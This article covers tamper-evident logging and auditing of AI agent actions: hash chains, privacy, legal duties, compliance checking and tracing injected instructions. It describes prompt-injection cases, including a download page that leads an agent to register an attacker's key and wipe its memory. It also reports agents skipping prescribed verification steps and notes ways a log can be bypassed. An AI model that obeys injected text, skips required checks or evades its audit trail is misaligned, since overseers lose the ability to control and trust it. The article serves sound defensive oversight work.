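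| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only when they affected the last event, as expected. It missed every fork because each version was internally consistent. The full system detected all the tampering and raised no false alarms. The mathematics practically guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. The middle column assumes that the verifier has the original tree. An attacker who could replace both the log and its tree would leave no mismatch.

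With all the layers on, recording took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. 100,000 events would take up about 51 megabytes, although long documents and tool results would need more. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the software has to sign the root when it closes a batch, which it could do in the background. On 38 real events from a coding agent, the full system took only 14 microseconds longer than a plain log.

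Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Larger batches cost less but take longer to close, and until a batch closes and the software anchors it, an attacker who takes over the computer can rewrite its events. At one event per second, a batch of 100 closes every 100 seconds and a batch of 1,000 about every 17 minutes.

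### Missing and false events

A hash chain can't show that every event reached the recorder. If the agent acts through a route that bypasses the recorder, the log will be incomplete but still pass every check. The same happens if someone suppresses an event before the software adds it to the chain.

Events can also go missing by accident. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that by default lets the agent continue if recording fails. This is reasonable when the agent is summarizing news, but a company may prefer to block a payment tool from running until its entry is in the log. A broken logger would then stop payments.

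Special hardware could prove that the tool gateway runs a known, unmodified program, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave that to future work. In the meantime, an auditor can compare the log with records that others keep. If the messaging service lists four messages from the agent and the log has only three, the log is incomplete.

The Flight Recorder also can't guarantee the accuracy of events written after an attacker has taken over the computer it runs on. The attacker can make the recorder log a false call, and the chain will preserve it just as it would a true one. Anchoring still protects earlier events, provided the operator can establish when the takeover happened. The auditor also needs a surviving copy of the log, because a published root proves that the log existed but can't be used to restore its contents.

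### Privacy and retention

A complete record may contain customers' details, private messages and login keys. AgentSight and AgentLoupe collect especially sensitive material because they capture the decrypted conversation with the model.

The Flight Recorder's chain can hold just hashes and basic details such as the tool's name and the time, with the content encrypted elsewhere. Each event $i$ in batch $t$ has its own key,

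$$k_{t,i} = \mathrm{HKDF}(K_t, \mathit{id}_i)$$

where HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, $K_t$ is the batch's key and $\mathit{id}_i$ is the event's identifier. An auditor who is investigating three events can receive three keys and learn nothing about the content of the others. If a court orders the operator to hand over $K_t$, however, the recipient can read the whole batch.

This arrangement complicates erasure. If the operator deletes an event's key but keeps the batch key $K_t$, they can regenerate the event's key. They can also regenerate $K_t$ if they keep the master secret it is derived from. Deleting every copy of the encrypted content is more certain, and the hash can stay in the chain.

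Sharif's format stores hashes in the audit log instead of raw inputs and outputs. A hash only weakly protects a value with few possibilities, such as a colleague's address, because anyone can hash every candidate and compare. A hash is also little use to an investigator who needs to know where Bob's message went. The draft allows operators to keep the raw content in a separate, access-controlled system, and those who expect to investigate incidents will need to do so.

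When someone has a legal right to erasure, Sharif replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that gives the reason and date. This changes the entry's hash, so the tombstone also stores the original hash, which lets the verifier accept the break in the chain. That rule alone would also let a person with access to the log replace an inconvenient entry with a tombstone. It is safer to add a signed entry for each deletion, naming whoever approved it.

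The draft recommends keeping records for at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others. Records for an agent with long-term memory may need to be kept longer, so that an investigator can still trace the source of a document the agent saved many months ago.

### Standards and legal duties

No finished standard covers this kind of record yet. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software, has conventions for naming the details of model calls, tool calls and agent steps. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists their status as "Development", so they may still change. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including new conventions for MCP in 1.39. According to TrueFoundry, the OpenTelemetry conventions now have their own repository but remain in development. An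 operator who adopts them should record which version each log uses.

TinyFish points out that the OpenTelemetry fields identify the version of the agent that ran, but not who authorised it or within what limits. The fields are adequate for recording a call and its result, but the operator will probably have to add others to record approvals and delegation.

Sharif's format is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. The IETF's website listed the first version as an individual submission, so it doesn't represent an IETF consensus. Two drafts from May 2026 deal with related problems. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose linking the user's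 intent, delegation, authorisation and execution across several agents' records. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the log's operator signs each entry with a key the agent doesn't have, so the agent can't forge its own log entries.

The EU AI Act's legal duties on logging apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The main duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. A company could therefore comply with a log that would carry little weight in a dispute about its own conduct.

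Sharif's draft says that these duties apply from 2 August 2026, but that date was already out of date when the draft appeared. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and, according to the law firm Cooley, took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that it postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the logging duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates:

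- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants.
- 2 August 2028 for AI covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products such as medical devices.

Once the duties apply, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Organisations that use a high-risk system also have a six-month minimum under Article 26(6) (BAUER GROUP, *Record-Keeping*).

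## Auditing the record for departures from the plan

Suppose Bob misses the meeting, and the operator asks an auditor to find out why. The auditor has the log, the stored plan and the policy. The auditor first verifies the log, then recovers the plan and the rules in force, compares them with the calls, classifies each difference, traces its cause, and states what cannot be determined from the record.

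### What a sound audit needs

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that, for each action that matters, an audit should state what happened, in what context, whether the action complied, who was responsible and what protects the evidence. They work backwards from these answers to the separate condition each one depends on.

| Condition | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
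|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | The log contains a database call but not the query or the result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log contains the email that went out but not an earlier version that a rule blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | A rule requires approval, and the log has no field for it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that made the call but not the one that delegated the job |
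| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Somebody could have edited the entries unnoticed |

In the blocked email example, the agent changed the text after the block, and a person approved the new version. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell a clean run from a retry that bypassed the rule.

Collecting this evidence need not slow an agent much. Aegis, a monitor described by Nian and colleagues, checks each call against a policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. In their test of 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of calls. That is far more than the Flight Recorder's 48 microseconds, but it includes a network round trip and the policy check. It is also small compared with the second or more that a model typically takes to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked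 set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It records who made each call but not the whole chain of delegation. All the evidence comes from tools that Nian and colleagues built themselves, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

### Verifying the log and recovering the plan

The auditor first checks the hash chain, the published roots and any outside records. If the operator signed the log only after the incident, the auditor can use the signature to detect changes made after the signing but not before it.

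Next, the auditor needs the rules that applied at the time. If the operator responded to Bob's complaint by adding a rule on recipients in policy version 13, the auditor still has to judge the message under version 12.

A plan is harder to recover if nobody stored it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could extract a stated plan and match it with a log in only 2,646 of their 5,851 coding sessions. In 535 sessions the agent had written both a structured task list and a prose plan, and the two agreed poorly, scoring 0.275 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The task lists usually followed the user's request, while the prose covered the next few steps in the code. An auditor may therefore find different departures depending on which text they use to reconstruct the plan.

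### Complies, violates or undecidable

A rule checked against a log can have three verdicts: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log can't settle it. Nian and colleagues call the last verdict undecidable. Let $F$ be the set of fields a rule needs and $R$ the set that the log contains for the relevant steps. Then

$$F \not\subseteq R \;\Rightarrow\; \text{undecidable}$$

Suppose a policy has 20 rules, six of which require a person's approval for some action. If the log has no approval field, the auditor can check compliance with at most 14 of the rules. Recording more calls wouldn't help, because the new entries would lack the same field.

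The formula is slightly too strict for rules with several conditions. If a refund must be under £100 and have approval, a £500 refund breaks the rule even if the approval field is missing. An auditor can avoid the problem by splitting such a rule in two.

If the log contains the necessary fields, a program can apply the rules. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) divides the work between a labeller and a conventional program called TRAC. The labeller, which may be a language model or ordinary code, marks which propositions are true at each event. TRAC then rewrites the rule as the condition that the rest of the log must satisfy. For example, suppose a rule forbids a refund before a policy check. A greeting leaves the rule unchanged. A policy check turns it into "true", so nothing later in the session can violate it. If a refund comes first, the rule becomes "false",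 and TRAC reports the violation and the events that led to it.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts of "satisfied" and "violated" are correct if every label is correct. Ordinary code can label most tool calls, for example by labeling any call to the refund tool as a refund. Deciding whether a customer's message counts as confirmation may require a model, and the proof doesn't cover the model's labeling mistakes.

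The researchers tested TRAC on logs from three simulated settings: package deliveries, cooking and science experiments. Small models that only labelled events for TRAC found violations more accurately than much larger models that judged whole logs. The researchers generated the correct answers by running TRAC on perfect labels, so only labelling errors could lower its score. But giving the larger models perfect labels didn't reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they had trouble reasoning about order. In a separate test on invented events, small models started making mistakes about whether event B came at some point after event A when the two were about ten steps apart. The leading models handled this rule well but got worse at a more complicated one as the gap grew. Newer models may do better, but an auditor has little reason to use a model for a check that a short program does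 exactly.

TRAC also has a verdict of "not violated or satisfied yet" for duties that are still open. This differs from "undecidable" because an open duty is settled when the session ends, while a check that needs an unrecorded approval field stays undecidable.

### Scoring a whole trace

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, combine the verdicts on many rules into a compliance score:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all the rules}}$$

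They tested seven models on twelve kinds of workflow that needed 2 to 50 calls. The tools did simple arithmetic, so an agent could get every answer by following the procedure. Each model made 360 runs without enforcement.

| Model | Ordering checks passed | Compliance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.2% | 0.909 | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 68.6% | 0.874 | 43.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% | 0.831 | 82.8% |
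| Gemma-4-31B | 29.2% | 0.789 | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.3% | 0.735 | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11.1% | 0.617 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% | 0.596 | 55.6% |

Every model did worst on the overall order of its calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always got the right answer but passed few of the ordering checks, so a correct answer from it is very weak evidence that it followed the procedure. Some of these failures may be harmless. Models sometimes made several calls at once where the procedure required them one at a time, which matters for an approval and a payment but usually not for reading two files.

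The score also depends on weights that someone has to choose. In one worked example, the weights add up to 46.5, so a trace that broke a single rule of weight 1 would score 0.98, even if that rule forbade paying strangers. An auditor should therefore list the broken rules and treat the score as a summary.

The same rules can guide an agent during a run. Blocking a bad call with a warning, but allowing it if the agent repeated it, raised the score for five of the seven models. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst setting for four models. Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as a reward to train a small model, and its share of correct answers on the benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. An auditor checking a model trained this way would want some rules that the reward did not include.

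### Comparing the log with the plan

Conformance checking compares the record of a process with a model of how the process should go. Factories and hospitals used it long before AI agents existed. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (Anderson and Reza, 2026) gives a simple version for software. A run conforms if it contains every required operation, in the required relation to the others, and no operation that the model explicitly forbids.

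Researchers built a small web service with three deliberate departures from its design and sent it 100,000 requests. The checker found that 81,088 of them conformed and identified which part of the design each of the others broke. The paper gives the conformance rate as 79.9%, but 81,088 out of 100,000 is 81.1%. A conformance rate is useful for tracking whether a system is drifting from its design, but much less useful for security, because one unauthorised payment in 100,000 runs still leaves a rate of 99.999%.

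A related metric, replay fitness, measures how well a process model can reproduce the log. According to *M2-PALE* (2026), fitness is perfect only if the model can replay every trace from start to finish. A model that allowed any call in any order would also have perfect fitness, so the auditor has to know how much the model allows.

Extra calls are the main difficulty. Anderson and Reza's method ignores any operation that the design neither requires nor forbids. This is sensible for a web service that logs a lot of routine detail, but an injected call may also be neither required nor forbidden, in which case the method would ignore it too.

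The divergence measure that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich apply to coding agents has the same blind spot. For a plan $P$ and a log $L$, both written as sequences of action types,

$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(P, L)}{|P|}$$

where $|P|$ is the number of planned steps and LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest list of steps that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the plan is READ, WRITE, EXECUTE and the log is READ, WRITE, NETWORK, EXECUTE. All three planned steps occur in order, so

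$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{3}{3} = 0$$

although the agent made a network call that nobody planned. If the agent had made no extra call but had swapped the last two steps, the divergence would be $1 - 2/3$, or about 0.33. A possibly harmless change of order therefore scores worse than a possibly hostile addition.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure additions separately, as the share of executed action types that were not in the plan. Here it is one in four, because NETWORK is new. But if the plan had included a network call, a second one to an attacker's server would leave both measures at zero. The false address for Bob would also leave them at zero, since the agent made exactly the planned calls. To catch these cases, the auditor has to compare tools, arguments and sources as well as action types.

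High divergence isn't good evidence of harm either. Average divergence in the coding sessions was 0.357, and agents abandoned 27.7% of their stated steps. Yet developers were no more likely to correct the agent's code later when divergence was high (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). The agents had announced these plans, but developers may never have approved them, so a departure from an approved plan could well matter more.

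### Retry, replanning, fault or attack

Once the auditor has a list of departures, each one needs an explanation.

| Explanation | What the log typically contains | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless retry | The same call again after an error | Whether the first call took effect, since a repeated payment may pay twice |
| Honest replanning | An error or a new fact, then another route to the same goal | Whether the new calls obey the rules and serve the user's request |
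| Fault | A skipped step, a misread result or an invented value | What information the agent had, and whether outside text prompted the departure |
| Injected action | A call or value that serves someone else's goal, after the agent read outside text | Which text it came from, and who could have written it |

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which traces errors through long runs, counts an action as replanning rather than a retry only if the agent has recognised the problem and the action takes a different path. Reloading a page, clicking back or repeating a query does not qualify. *AgentRx* (2026) separates connection failures and blocks by safety policies from the agent's own errors, such as misreading a tool's output or misunderstanding the user's goal. It also calls for identifying the exact step at which the run failed.

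Agents commonly depart from a plan without any attacker involved. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 11.5% of reports described an agent departing from the expected course of a task, such as a plan agreed with the user. An auditor who treated every departure as an attack would raise many false alarms.

Skipped steps are easy to miss because the answer may still be right. In *One Step at a Time* (2026), agents tested on a set of customer-verification tasks ran none of the prescribed verification tools in 31% to 49% of their correct answers. To detect this, Elkoussy and Perez suggest checking that every name, file path and number in an answer appeared in some tool result. When they asked Qwen3.5-397B where to find functions in public code, it answered correctly in 49.7% of runs with the default prompt, but none of those answers passed the check. A refusal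 passes automatically because it contains nothing to check.

An agent can replan without recovering from its error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs with errors. In 34 of them the agent responded to the error, usually by retrying or replanning, but it never fully removed the error and partly removed it in only four. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false assumption behind it. The sample seems to consist of failed runs, which would leave out most successful repairs. Even so, the auditor should check whether later calls still use the incorrect value.

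The hardest distinction is between genuine replanning and an injected action because, as *AgentSentry* (2026) observes, the same action can be a legitimate continuation or be caused by outside text. The auditor has to find out what prompted the call.

### Finding the text behind a call

If each event records its sources, an auditor can easily trace a false value, such as Bob's address, back to the post. An injected instruction can be harder to trace because it may prompt several calls that share no data. In an example from *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a repository. Text on the download page also gets the agent to register an attacker's access key and later clear its own memory. The call that clears the memory has no arguments, so nothing in it leads back to the key or the page.

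AgentTracer starts from one suspicious call and traces back to the user's request. It uses the agent's written reasoning to work out which earlier results prompted each call. It then compares each call's action, target and constraints with what the request allows, and follows the unauthorised calls back to the outside text.

Yao and colleagues mixed logs of successful attacks with 9,000 harmless calls from 1,800 other requests. AgentTracer found where the hostile text had entered in 94.17% of cases, which was 18% to 54% better than existing methods. Its reconstructed attack paths had a precision of 93.56%, so few of the calls on them were harmless. Precision doesn't measure how many of the attacker's calls the paths missed.

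AgentTracer needs an unaltered log that includes the agent's reasoning. The Flight Recorder does not record this reasoning, and even when a log includes it, it may omit the text that influenced a call. AgentTracer also does not cover attacks that supply a false address without an instruction.

*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead presents AttnLocate, a system that reads the model's attention, the internal numbers that determine how much each piece of output draws on each piece of input. A small neural network finds the passage that acted as an instruction for the call, and a policy then determines whether the passage's source had the authority to give instructions. The overlap between the passage found and the true one averaged 0.743, where 1 is an exact match.

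AttnLocate detected 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the rest. In a direct comparison on three model settings, it detected 91.0% to 94.7%, with false alarm rates of 5.6% to 7.0%. *TracLLM* (2025), an earlier method for tracing a model's output to the text that caused it, detected 87.3% to 90.0%, with false alarm rates of 12.9% to 17.4%.

These rates would still be a problem in a search through a large log. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calls are unauthorised. The share of flagged calls that really are unauthorised would be

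$$\frac{0.934 \times 10}{0.934 \times 10 + 0.067 \times 990} \approx 12\%$$

The method therefore seems better suited to explaining a call that the auditor already knows is unauthorised. It also needs access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. It caught 97.2% of unauthorised calls for the shortest inputs but 85.7% for those over 2,048 tokens, and real agent sessions are often far longer.

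An auditor could also replay the session without the suspect text and see whether the call disappears. However, Gruber and Hilgert (2026), who studied the traces that the OpenClaw assistant leaves on a computer, point out in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* that identical inputs need not produce identical traces. A call that disappears in one replay might have disappeared even with the text present, so the auditor should repeat the session several times with the text and several times without it.

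### What the auditor has to leave open

Sometimes the log is missing, for example because someone copied several agents' output into a report and discarded the rest. Nian and colleagues describe a way to recover part of what was lost by identifying which agent wrote which text. While each agent writes, software slightly adjusts its choice of words according to a secret key, and an auditor with the right records can later detect the pattern. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of the text to the right agent.

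When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, the method's attribution score was only 21.5% to 24.5%. Other methods scored at most 4.2%, but a random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so this result is hard to interpret. The method has to be in place before the incident, and it can't restore a missing approval or show whether an agent obeyed a rule.

Even a complete log leaves some questions open. For the message to Bob, the auditor's findings might be:

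- The log is intact and agrees with the messaging service's own records.
- The message complied with policy version 12, which had no rule on where a recipient's address could come from.
- The agent made the three planned calls in order and no others.
- The address came from a post in the channel, and the log identifies the account that posted it.
- The log can't settle whether the account's owner wrote the post or somebody else had taken over the account. The channel's login records might.
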